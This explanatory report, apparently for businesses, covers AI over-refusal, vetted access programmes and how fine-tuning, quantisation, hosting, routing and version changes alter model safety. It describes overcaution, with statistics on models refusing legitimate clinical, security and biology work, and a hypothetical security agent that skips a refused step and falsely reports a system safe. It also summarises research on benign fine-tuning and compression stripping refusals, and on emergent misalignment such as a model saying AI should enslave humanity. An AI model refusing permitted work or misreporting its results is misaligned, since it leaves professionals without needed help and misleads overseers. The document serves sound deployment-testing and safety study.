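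An overly cautious model can also mislabel something rather than refuse. *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026) examines models that check treatment recommendations for tumour boards, the panels of specialists who discuss cancer cases. The model should mark some recommendations as partially supported so that a clinician reviews them. If it marks one of these as unsupported, a count of refusals would miss the mistake because the model still gave an answer.

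### When a refusal is dangerous

AppSec Santa (2026) describes a defender investigating a worm that targeted Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The defender asked Claude Code which files the worm searched and where it sent what it stole, and a filter blocked the request. This is only one person's account, but in Campbell and colleagues' contest data, the models were also least helpful with some of the work that matters most during an attack. They refused 43.8% of requests about making systems harder to attack and 34.3% of requests about analysing malware, but none about reading logs.

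Models can refuse legitimate requests from clinicians too. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) tested 20 models on 610 conversations about mental health. Claude Opus 5 refused ten, mostly questions about psychiatric medication and requests from clinicians about a patient's care. Fable 5 refused three, all about diseases such as Alzheimer's, and the other 18 models refused none. Opus 5's refusal rate of 1.6% is low, but a nurse who needs to check a dose during a night shift may not have time to find another source.

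One refusal can stop an entire automated process. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that design proteins by running a series of scientific tools, and if the model refuses at any step, the job ends. In an earlier test that the paper cites, three of six leading models refused every task. Campbell and colleagues worry about a worse outcome, in which a security agent gets a refusal, skips the step and reports that the system is safe.

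Staff may also work around the refusal. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton quotes a block message that suggested switching to an older Claude model. An employee could just as easily paste the request into a personal account with another company, where the employer's filters and record-keeping don't apply.

The models that refuse least may also be the least safe. DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B refused under 1% of the biology requests in Weidener and colleagues' main test. The researchers also wrote 15 requests that any well-trained model should refuse and sent each one five times. Each model refused only one of the 75 attempts.

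### Why most blocked requests can be legitimate

Suppose a business receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter stops 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest.

| | Harmful | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 95 | 1,998 | 2,093 |
| Answered | 5 | 97,902 | 97,907 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Suppose a model receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its filter blocks most of the harmful ones but also 2% of the legitimate ones. It would wrongly block about 2,000 requests, so more than 95% of the requests it blocked would be legitimate, even if it caught all 100 harmful ones. Cutting the share of legitimate requests blocked to 0.1% would leave about 100 wrongful blocks, roughly as many as the harmful requests stopped.

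The filter blocks about 21 legitimate requests for each harmful one it stops. That may be justified to stop someone who wants to make a biological weapon, but not to stop someone who wants a rude limerick.

The 1,998 wrongful blocks will fall mainly on people whose ordinary work resembles the harmful requests, so a filter that most staff never notice could make the product useless to a toxicologist. If the blocks were spread evenly, most people would meet one occasionally and rephrase, but long agent jobs would still often be interrupted. If each step of a 50-step job had an independent 2% chance of being blocked, the agent would finish without a block only about 36% of the time (0.98^50 ≈ 0.364).

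*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology questions when it launched Fable 5, because it believed the model could give a weapon-maker serious help. The filter included a "safety margin" of requests that were very probably harmless, and Anthropic accepted that it would block many legitimate requests. Blocking so broadly let everyone else use the model weeks or months earlier.

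Refusals can block legitimate work in biology. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that the model refused questions on five of eight benchmarks, at rates from 8.0% to 99.4%. On two of the medical exams, the refusals were concentrated in basic science, such as physiology and how drugs act on the body. On a test of rare diseases, the model refused nearly all the cases involving inherited metabolic disorders.

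Those results date from July. In August Anthropic retrained the filter with more detailed rules about harmless uses, and in its own tests the new filter diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. Requests involving virology, toxicology or molecular design still went to the weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research.

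### How researchers measure over-refusal

Early tests measured whether models would refuse safe requests that merely sounded dangerous. XSTest, from 2023, had 250 handwritten prompts. According to Weidener and colleagues, OR-Bench followed with 80,000 and found that the safer of the 32 models it tested tended to refuse harmless requests more often.

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six recent models on prompts from ten public test sets and found that the classic over-refusal sets are nearly saturated, meaning they no longer separate the models much. A good score on one of them is weak evidence of how a model will handle a specialist's work, so researchers have begun to write tests for particular fields.

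Weidener and colleagues built their test from 47 groups of three biology requests. Within each group, the task stays the same, such as designing a protein that binds tightly to a target, and only the target changes. The target might be an ordinary human protein in the first request, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium in the second, and a toxin that the US government controls in the third. In May 2026, the researchers put each of the 141 requests to 19 models five times. Refusal rates ranged from under 1% to about 95%.

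A low refusal rate can also mean that a model accepts dangerous requests. The researchers therefore scored each model by subtracting its refusal rate on the harmless targets from its rate on the most dangerous ones. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.787, although six models refused more often. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at refusing the dangerous requests.

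This score treats refusing the dangerous targets as correct. But those requests were framed as legitimate research, and a laboratory with permission to study the toxin would want an answer. (The separate 15 requests had no such framing.)

In general medicine, outright refusals seem rare. *HealMed* (2026) tested four models on medical questions in nine languages. GPT-4o refused most often, at 0.44% overall, mainly because it refused 1.5% of questions in Swahili and 2% in Zulu. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06%. The test counted a refusal only if the reply contained no useful information, so it would have missed evasive answers. According to *OpenMTB-Audit*, models tested on CARES, another medical test set, both helped with harmful requests and refused safe ones.

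Some evidence also bears on legal advice. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison and Manuali (2026) asked models to help people get around rules that were unjust, absurd, imposed without authority, or open to justified exceptions. Across 18 model set-ups, the models refused 75.4% of the time. In 57.5% of cases, they discussed why the rule might not deserve obedience but still declined to help. These aren't lawyers' requests, and people will disagree about which rules are indefensible. Still, an advice service for tenants would want to know whether its model will refuse to help them get around a rule their landlord made up.

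A buyer can't assume that a model's refusal rate in one field will hold in another. Fable 5 refused 0.5% of the mental health conversations but nearly every question on one biomedical benchmark.

### Partial answers and better instructions

A model can give the safe part of an answer instead of refusing. If a parent asks how many tablets would be dangerous for a toddler, the model can leave out the number, tell the parent to call poison control now, and list what the call handler will need to know. This is better than refusing, and arguably better than giving the number.

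Partial answers work less well when they change the subject. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), which examines mental health support, counts replies that redirect the conversation as refusals, because they too can fail to meet the person's need. Partial answers are also risky in automated work, where the next program may not detect that something is missing. The model should include a note of what it left out, and the software should check for that note.

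A business can also tell the model who its users are. The clinic might write that its tool serves only pharmacists, who need exact doses. How much this helps depends on the model. When Weidener and colleagues tried four alternative sets of instructions on five models, refusal rates moved by at most 6.7 percentage points for the two Anthropic models and by 26.7 to 86.7 points for the other three.

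Rewriting the instructions does little for a business if the model's refusals barely respond to them. But if instructions can change the refusal rate by 86.7 points, a careless edit or a false claim about the users could remove most of the model's caution.

Anthropic's filters block requests for a model to write out its internal reasoning, and a business can trigger them by accident if the template in its instructions includes a box labelled "reasoning". Anthropic doesn't recommend a substitute model for these requests, so the business has to change the template.

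### Vetted access

Developers can check customers' identities and give approved ones a less restricted model. This changes the base rate of harmful requests. If only one in 100,000 requests from approved security teams is harmful, the filter in the earlier example would block about 2,000 legitimate requests to stop that one, so loosening it makes sense. This reasoning fails if a criminal steals an approved account, which is why developers ask customers so much about how they protect passwords and keys.

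In April 2026 the two largest developers took different approaches. Anthropic gave only about 40 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, while OpenAI was adding tiers for verified users, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Their programmes now look more alike. The table compares Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* as of December with Daybreak as OpenAI described it in November.

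| | Anthropic's programme | OpenAI's Daybreak |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive work | Defense Access, for organisations and individuals | Blue, for organisations and individuals |
| Authorised attacks and exploit-building | Red Team Access, for up to 75 users in an organisation | Red, for organisations only |
| Testing critical systems such as power grids | Specialized Access, for up to 25 users, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | No separate tier |
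| Models | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet, from Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 onwards | Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models; Red adds Astra and specialised security models |
| Work for customers | Needs separate approval | Not allowed; OpenAI points to a partner programme |

Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days and Red Team Access applications within two weeks, though high demand is slowing Red Team reviews. Applicants must confirm that they use multi-factor authentication and replace their access keys at least every seven days. From December 15, Defense Access will no longer allow long-lived keys. Anthropic normally keeps participants' data to look for misuse. It prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data, among other things, in every tier.

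OpenAI's Blue tier reduces refusals on Luna but not on the more capable Astra, so a defender with Blue access may have to choose between greater capability and fewer refusals. Buying OpenAI's services doesn't guarantee admission to Daybreak, and approved customers still have to switch it on.

Approved customers also take on legal risk. Under OpenAI's published terms for its security programme, as of August, a customer must cover OpenAI's costs if someone uses the customer's approved credentials in breach of the rules and a third party claims damages. The usual limits on the customer's liability don't apply. OpenAI can also suspend access without a refund.

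Biology programmes work similarly. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* limits customers to the uses in their approved applications and requires them to report suspected misuse within 24 hours. In September, OpenAI opened its specialised biology model, GPT-Rosalind, to eligible organisations worldwide, according to its *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program loosens the biology safeguards on its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models.

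These programmes suit a company's own specialists much better than they suit an integrator. A security firm that wants to sell a chatbot for analysing malware can't get Anthropic's looser safeguards for it, because Anthropic isn't yet accepting products that customers can prompt directly. The firm could change its business so that its own staff use Claude and send customers finished reports.

### Fallback to a second model

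If a filter blocks a request, the software can send it to another model. Anthropic sets stricter filters on models that could do more damage, so a less capable model can often answer. Its own apps switch models automatically, but businesses that build on its API have to set this up themselves, as Anthropic warns on its help pages.

Businesses can let Anthropic pick the substitute model or name up to three of their own. Either way, the software switches models only after a filter block. If the model itself writes a polite refusal, the software treats it as an answer and doesn't switch. If the substitute is overloaded, the user gets the original block, so a business needs enough spare capacity on the substitute for its busiest hours. Haiku 5.5, the cheapest current Claude model, has no automatic fallback on Anthropic's servers, so its buyers have to do more of the work themselves.

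A business sometimes pays for a blocked request and then pays again to get the work done. Anthropic charges for blocks that arrive partway through a reply, and for blocks in categories where it measures few false alarms, including biology. It doesn't charge for security blocks that arrive before any output.

The larger problem is that a weaker model answers instead. After one switch, Anthropic's system normally keeps sending the conversation to that model for about an hour, to avoid repeated blocks. If a patient asked the clinic's chatbot one question that triggered the filter, the weaker model could answer everything that followed, including a hard question about a baby's fever.

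The business may not notice a refusal if another model answers instead. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes how people testing Fable 5 in Claude Code had to search the logs to find which answers had come from Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's API names the model that replied, but someone has to record the name and check it.

### Who should set the limits?

Campbell and colleagues want models to consider a customer's authority. Security teams already keep formal records of who may test what, and a model could use them. The researchers also argue that refusals burden defenders more than attackers, who can choose a model without safeguards.

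*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) gives less weight to the customer's explanation, since a malicious user can lie. It proposes judging the technical content by how much the answer would contribute to an attack, how dangerous that attack would be, how much the answer would help defenders, how often legitimate users need it, and how complex the work is. This would let a developer answer many routine questions without asking who the user is. But the framework can't settle the hardest cases, where a penetration tester and a criminal need the same exploit.

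The case for fixed limits is strongest when a mistake would hurt people outside the business. A drug company can accept risks to its own data, but not the risk of an epidemic on everyone else's behalf. Anthropic makes a related argument that Fable 5 could give an attacker abilities unavailable elsewhere. If that is right, it matters less that attackers can choose another model.

That argument doesn't cover everything developers refuse. A hospital that restricts a tool to its pharmacists, checks their logins and reviews their work has a good claim to decide whether the tool gives dosing information. Anthropic also blocks requests that could help develop competing AI models, which its commercial terms restrict. Goldman reports that Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI told followers in June that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own AI research while sabotaging others who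 tried to do the same. Anthropic said the restriction avoids speeding up the developers most willing to break its terms. But a developer that benefits commercially from a limit shouldn't be the only one to judge whether safety requires it.

Anthropic and OpenAI fix some limits for everyone and adjust others for customers they have vetted, so access now depends heavily on passing the vetting. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says the company considers an applicant's legal environment and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a researcher complains that vetting favours selected institutions and leaves ordinary academics, including those in Brazil, with blanket refusals. OpenAI's *Life Science Research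 Special Access Program* acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. A small laboratory without a compliance department may struggle to prove that its research is safe.

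## What happens when the model in use is no longer the one that was tested?

Suppose the clinic has tested a model on questions about fevers, overdoses and suicide, and is happy with the answers. Those results describe one version of the model with one set of instructions and filters. They may no longer hold if someone trains the model further, compresses it, moves it to another host, sends some questions to a cheaper model or replaces it with a newer version. The clinic may not notice, because the chatbot can keep the same name and still answer ordinary questions well.

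*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a safety document that would explicitly cover only a single release. Anyone who fine-tuned and redistributed the model would have to update or replace the document, using new test results.

### How harmless training data weakens refusals

To fine-tune a model, a business supplies *N* example requests *x* with the answers *y* it wants. Training then reduces the loss, *L* = −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(*y* | *x*), where *p* is the probability the model assigns to each example answer. If the examples are all about appointments and opening hours, the loss includes no refusals. A change that makes the model more likely to help with every request can lower the loss, and training does not penalize that change for also making the model more likely to help someone poison another person.

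Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning can make models less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when the training data has no malicious purpose. They used Alpaca and Dolly, two popular sets of everyday instructions with helpful answers.

More recent models have the same weakness. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned eight open-weight chat models on harmless data to make 138 versions. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests that the model helped with rose by at least 10 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B originally refused to explain how to rob a bank. A version trained on 1,600 Alpaca examples began its answer with a plan for the robbery, while a version given the same amount of training on school maths problems still refused.

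The type of data made a large difference. The main experiment used LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters unchanged. Alpaca weakened all 21 versions trained on it this way, typically by 22 points, while versions trained on maths problems or medical exam questions mostly stayed within a few points of the originals. A clinic that wants to teach a model medical facts therefore probably has less to worry about than one that wants it to answer patients in a friendly house style, because examples of that style would look more like Alpaca.

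The clinic shouldn't rely on this pattern, though. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training on the same set of maths problems substantially weakened the same Llama model. Differences in the training recipe may explain the conflict. Even with an identical recipe, Cao and colleagues found that changing the random seed typically changed the rate of harmful compliance by about 5 points and sometimes by as much as 26. A business that retrains its model every month would need to test each month's version.

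Fine-tuning all of a model's parameters weakened safety more than LoRA did. Llama 3.1 8B helped with 0.7% of harmful requests before fine-tuning, while the versions with all parameters fine-tuned helped with 53.5% to 84.4%.

Training a model on very little data can undo its safety behavior, even if the data is harmless. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), models that had refused nearly all harmful requests answered up to 85.7% of them after training on 100 harmless examples. Their accuracy on a science test fell by only about 10%, so a business checking whether its model still worked might have been satisfied.

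### What the training damages, and how to repair it

After fine-tuning, a model could start helping bank robbers because it no longer recognises their requests as harmful, or because it recognises the harm and answers anyway. Cao and colleagues distinguished between these explanations using a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. They trained the probe on each original model and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions.

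At the last word of the request, the probe could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly in every version. Just before the answer began, it missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the versions with weakened refusals. So the information about harm is still there, but it has less influence on the reply. (The probe shows what information the model carries, which may differ from what the model uses.)

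This suggests that refusals should be fairly easy to restore, and Guo and colleagues found that a few safety examples could do it. Starting the model's reply with the opening of a refusal halved the rate of harmful answers without any training.

Restoring a model's safeguards without side effects is hard. *DataRx* (2026) found that mixing randomly chosen safety examples into the training data gave very inconsistent protection. Too much safety training also makes models refuse harmless requests. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), a model trained only on hard jailbreak prompts refused about a third of plainly harmless requests. Adding an equal number of harmless prompts written like jailbreaks cut this to 14–17%, but the jailbreak success rate rose from 2.1% to 5.1% in the better of two versions.

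Other defences restrict how training can change the model. *RefusalGuard* describes one that preserved refusals much better than ordinary LoRA, but in one comparison the model solved 63.5% of maths problems with it and 72.5% without it. Guo and colleagues found that LoRA itself gives some protection compared with full retraining, but the benefit shrinks as the training data grows.

A business could also try to remove damaging examples from its training data. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), earlier researchers picked 100 harmless examples whose effect on the parameters resembled that of harmful ones. Training on these raised the success rate of attacks to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples. But Guo and colleagues found that random examples did about as much damage as selected ones, so filtering the data may not be enough.

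Fine-tuning through a developer's own service may be safer. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that GPT-4o mini's answers became less harmful on average after it was trained on the Alpaca and Dolly datasets through OpenAI's service, unlike those of the open-weight models in the study. OpenAI's log recorded that the service had run a safety evaluation. The results varied a lot between runs, and GPT-4o mini is now an old model.

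### When narrow training changes behaviour broadly

Besides weakening refusals, bad training data can cause harmful behavior outside the task being trained. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. The model then began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, saying, for example, that AI should enslave humanity. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

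According to Nature Asia's *整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある*, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time and gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions. The original model gave misaligned answers to 0% of them. The 20% figure comes from eight selected questions. On a broader set of 48, the rate was 6%, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026).

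The effect depends on what the examples imply about the assistant giving the answers. When the researchers presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, most of the misalignment disappeared. One explanation is that the model learned something like a malicious character from its original training text, and that flawed code offered as honest help strengthens it.

Few businesses would deliberately train a model on bad advice, but a company might use its own old code, which contains flaws, or a clinic might use years of messages to patients that contain outdated doses. Nobody has shown that a small proportion of such errors is enough to cause misalignment. The experiments usually use data that are bad throughout, and *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) notes that harmless versions of the same datasets don't produce comparable misalignment.

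Some current models are much less susceptible to the effect than others. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets known to cause it and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination. If a model misbehaved at rate *r* before fine-tuning and *r′* afterwards, its score was (*r′* − *r*)/(1 − *r*), the increase as a share of the largest increase possible. A rise from 20% to 60% would score 0.5.

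Ministral 3 14B averaged 0.565 and Llama 3.3 70B averaged 0.306. The two newest models had the best (lowest) averages, 0.079 for Gemma 4 31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8 27B. Model size made no clear difference. But Gemma scored 0.425 on deception, and Qwen's low score may have a technical cause, since LoRA applies to a smaller part of its unusual design. The researchers also trained each combination only once.

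A business that uses the wrong test could easily miss emergent misalignment. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the original eight questions, yet discrimination had clearly increased (a score of 0.18). Refusal tests may miss the problem too. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that it appears mostly as harmful answers to harmless questions, while answers to harmful questions hardly change. A clinic that had fine-tuned a model would need to check both that it still refuses to help with a poisoning and that it still gives sound advice about a headache.

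### What the defences against it cost

*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) compares several defences that a developer could build into a fine-tuning service. The table shows results for a small Qwen model trained on subtly bad medical advice.

| Defence during training | Misaligned answers to general questions | Bad answers to medical questions | Main cost |
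|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.75% | 51.73% | – |
| Penalise drift from the original model | 1.58% | 35.77% | Stopped the model learning arithmetic with redefined symbols |
| Push the model towards an "evil" direction during training, so that it learns to compensate | 0.17% | 29.67% | Ruined a separate maths task that used trial-and-error training |
| Tell the model during training that it is evil | 9.75% | 52.47% | Weak protection in this small model |
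| Mix in 5% random harmless examples | 4.42% | 52.00% | More incoherent answers |
| Mix in 5% selected harmless examples | 1.48% | 52.35% | Needs a one-off scoring of the candidate examples |

The researchers preferred the selected examples because they reduced the general misalignment without stopping the model from learning its task. But the task here was giving bad medical advice, and the protected model still did so about half the time. A clinic would worry far more about that advice than about the model's answers on enslaving humanity. When the researchers trained the same model on correct medical answers instead, it gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. Cleaning the data is therefore more useful to the clinic than any defence in the table.

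Some defences may also hide the problem. Under one defence, a model learns to misbehave only when told that it is evil, so a similar instruction may bring the behaviour back later. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that developers already use this defence in leading models, and that adding another type of training data makes the behaviour less likely to return.

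Repairs after training are less complete. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised Llama 3.3 70B's rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Adjusting the model's internal activity while it ran lowered the rate only to between 20.8% and 24.2%.

### Choosing a ready-made fine-tune

A clinic that downloads a medical model from a public site relies on someone else's training, usually without having seen the data. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, compared public versions of two small models with the developers' own chat versions to see what buyers might get.

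Eight variants of Llama 3.2 1B scored an average of 4.9 points lower on safety than the chat version, but results varied widely. One fine-tuned variant scored 14.2 points lower, while another scored 6.2 points higher. The average also includes a variant without chat training and one whose maker had deliberately removed its refusals, so it doesn't measure the effect of ordinary fine-tuning. The variants of a small Qwen model were no less safe on average but refused more harmless requests.

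Specialist models show the same variety. *TRIDENT* (2025) tested 19 models against professional codes of ethics in law, finance and medicine, and found that specialised models often failed where strong general ones met basic expectations. But *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) found that a small medical version of Llama gave unsafe answers to 4.8% of 1,100 high-risk medical questions, compared with 8.7% for the much larger Grok 4.3. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* suggests that medical training can go wrong because it rewards a model for answering clinical questions, which may weaken its tendency to decline some of them. The UltraMedical models show that careful developers can avoid this.

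Buyers can rarely tell from the documentation which kind they are getting. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) found that only 9.76% of about 98,000 models on Hugging Face came with any safety risk assessment. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found in a sample of 100 models that even when documentation mentions safety tests, it rarely describes them in depth.

But the buyer can usually download the original model too and ask both the same questions. If the medical version answers dangerous questions that the original refused, the buyer can choose another model or try to repair this one. Han and Takahashi's repair extracts a "safety direction" from the original chat model and adds it to the fine-tuned ones without further training. It raised the Llama versions' safety scores by about 8.5 points, more than fine-tuning had lowered them. In the Qwen versions,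 gains in safety came with a larger rise in over-refusal and a larger loss of general ability than in the Llama versions.

### Compressed copies

Developers usually store each of a model's parameters as a 16-bit number. Quantisation to 4 bits rounds each to one of 16 values, so the quantised copy takes up about a quarter of the space. The rounding slightly changes every calculation the model makes. The answers usually remain about as good, and many businesses check only the quality of the answers.

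Storing a model at lower precision can make it refuse fewer harmful requests without reducing the quality of its text. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) covers 51 combinations of six small models and various storage formats. In nine of them, text quality stayed within two points of the original or improved, while the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by at least 10 points. In the worst case, a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 1B scored 8.5 points higher on quality, but its refusal rate was 68 points lower.

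Two popular 4-bit formats, AWQ and GPTQ, accounted for seven of these nine cases. In GGUF, a third family of formats, copies with about five bits or more per parameter changed refusals by less than three points.

*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) found smaller effects in both directions. A 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 3B complied with 34.8% of a set of jailbreak prompts, compared with 45.0% for the original. The copy also refused more harmless requests that were written like jailbreaks, so its lower compliance wasn't a sign of better judgement. A 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5 3B was no worse on the jailbreak prompts, but when Kaya wrote the first few words of a harmful reply for it, it continued the reply more often than the original did. A third model showed no significant change, and neither did any of the 8-bit copies.

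Kaya then tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have changed the model's behaviour in the same way. Shuffling the rounding errors among the parameters, or replacing them with random noise, had almost no effect on average. Reversing the real errors reversed the change in behaviour, and scaling them changed it roughly in proportion. The effect therefore comes from the particular pattern of rounding errors, which differs between models and between compression methods.

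This explains much of why the studies disagree. Kadadekar found that an AWQ copy of Llama 3.2 3B refused 22.7 points less often, while Kaya found that a copy of a model with the same name, made with different software, refused more often. Kadadekar also measured refusals of direct requests, and Kaya used jailbreaks. A buyer has to compare the exact file it plans to use with the original, because the label "4-bit" doesn't show whether a copy is safe.

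That comparison needs plenty of prompts. In one of Kaya's tests, even the 8-bit copies got a different verdict on 3% to 10% of individual prompts, although the overall rates stayed about the same. A clinic that tried ten questions and saw one answer get worse would have learned almost nothing. Both studies used models with no more than about seven billion parameters, so they can't show how compression affects the much larger models that many businesses rent.

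### The same name at different hosts

A business that rents an open-weight model may be using a compressed copy without knowing it. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) looked at seven hosting services and found that only Together AI published the precision at which it ran each model. Together AI listed gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format, while Groq offered the same model without stating the precision.

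Hosts also add different protections. By default, Microsoft's Azure applies content filters to OpenAI's models that are absent from OpenAI's own service. A clinic that tested on Azure and then moved to OpenAI could therefore lose a layer of protection, even with the same instructions. Moving the other way could cause unexpected blocks. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) adds that hosts of open-weight models differ in how much text they accept and how they handle requests. It concludes that a model's name isn't enough to identify what a business is using.

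A business can reduce this uncertainty by testing through the host it will use. Replicate, another host, labels each version with a code calculated from its contents, so a business can later confirm that it is using the version it tested by checking that the codes match.

### Routing to a cheaper model

Some businesses, like AT&T, save money by routing each request to one of several models. Developers also use routing, and *MultiTurnRoute* (2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-5 and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry among the commercial services that have used it.

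Suppose the clinic's router sends 80% of requests to a small model that fails on 2% of them, and 20% to a large model that fails on 0.2%. The product's failure rate is

0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 0.2% = 1.64%,

which is about eight times what the clinic would expect if it had tested only the large model. The small model causes nearly 98% of the failures. Replacing the large model with a perfect one would reduce the overall rate only to 1.6%, whereas halving the small model's failures would reduce it to 0.84%.

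These figures work only if each model's failure rate is measured on the requests it actually receives. A good router sends the small model easy questions, so that model may fail less often in the product than in a general test. A bad router can raise the small model's failure rate by sending it harder questions. For example, a router that judges difficulty by length and wording might send it a parent's question about a baby's fever, because the question is short and simply worded.

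Most routers aren't designed to prevent this. They predict the quality and cost of each model's answer, according to *MultiTurnRoute*, and they treat each message separately. A patient might first describe a serious infection and then ask, "How many can I take?" A router that processes only the second message can't account for how serious a wrong answer could be.

*Rethinking Quality in Large Language Model Routing* (2026) makes a similar criticism about security. Existing routers combine everything into one measure of quality, so they could send an attacker's message to the model least able to resist it. The paper's router predicts usefulness and security separately, and gives security more weight when a message looks like an attack.

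*RADE* (2026) argues that a router should also consider how bad a failure would be, and should be able to pass a request to a stronger model after the cheap one has answered, for example if a check finds conflicting evidence. For the clinic, this could mean sending every message about medicines, symptoms or children to the large model, however easy the message looks and despite the extra cost.

The clinic would also have to test the router on real messages, including misspelled ones. *False Floors* (2026) warns that safety evaluations of routers become unreliable when requests differ from those in the test.

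### When the developer changes the version

Developers often offer a model under an alias, a general name that they can point to a newer version at any time. Abraham and Bucknall report that DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months. A clinic that tested the model once a year would have spent most of that time using a version it had never tested.

A business can instead pin a version, which means requesting it by a name that always refers to the same model. All nine developers that Abraham and Bucknall examined offered names for particular versions, but only five clearly documented how to pin one. Two published a list of which version each alias currently pointed to, and two marked safety-related changes in their release notes.

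Even when a customer pins a model version, the developer may still change its filters or hidden instructions. The customer must also trust the developer about which model is running, because none of the nine developers gave outsiders a way to check that it was the one in the published safety report. OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5, for example, used general names such as "gpt-5-main" and didn't identify which of the dated versions on sale OpenAI had tested.

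A developer can deliberately change a model's behaviour in an update. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) report says that its 2.0 models were much safer than the 1.5 models but refused too many harmless requests, so Google trained 2.5 to refuse less. Some of 2.5's automated safety scores got worse, but staff who read the flagged answers found mostly false alarms and minor lapses, concentrated in requests for sexually suggestive or hateful content, often for fiction. Many businesses would welcome that trade-off, but a company whose app writes stories for children might not, and it could still be relying on good results from the older version.

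Updates can also break software in small ways. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) compares several Claude models on the same programming tasks. One wrote JavaScript when the task called for Python. Because of security concerns, some returned empty data for a task that an older model had completed. Claude Sonnet 4 also passed every test of a database function one day and failed one test the next day. The researchers suspect an unannounced change to the service, but their study was small and manual, and models often answer the same request differently by chance.

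A company's normal controls may not catch any of this. *Recursive Governance* (2026) points out that businesses usually review changes they make themselves, which don't include a developer's new release. If the behaviour of a regulated product shifts significantly, the company may have to reassess the product or even notify a regulator, according to *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026).

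### When a version disappears

Pinning works only until the developer retires the version. Developers typically retire a version within 12 to 18 months of release, according to *AI Assurance* (2026). If the clinic takes six months to choose, test and launch a newly released model, it may be able to use that model for only six to twelve months before it needs another.

When a business replaces a model, *AI Assurance* recommends retesting each step that uses it, because a newer model may interpret the same instructions differently or apply its safety rules more strictly. A model may handle several steps for a single patient's question, such as checking it for danger, rewriting it as a search, and writing the answer.

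Short notice makes it much harder to test a replacement. How much notice a developer must give depends on the contract. Suppose the clinic needs 70 days for testing and the developer gives it 60. The clinic must then launch a model it hasn't finished testing or switch the chatbot off. It will be tempted to check that the new model works and put off testing it on the rarer, more dangerous questions.

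Switching hosts can sometimes let the clinic keep using a model for longer. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on April 20, 2026, while Amazon listed it until September 10. After switching, the clinic would have to check the new host's filters and settings. A downloaded model has no retirement date, but the clinic would have to keep it running itself.

*Recursive Governance* proposes suspending an AI agent whenever its underlying model changes, until the new version has passed its tests, with no exceptions for high-risk uses. This would be safe, but disruptive if the clinic started testing only when the change arrived. If the clinic tests each new version soon after release, while the old one is still available, it can switch when it is ready and go back if patients start getting worse answers.

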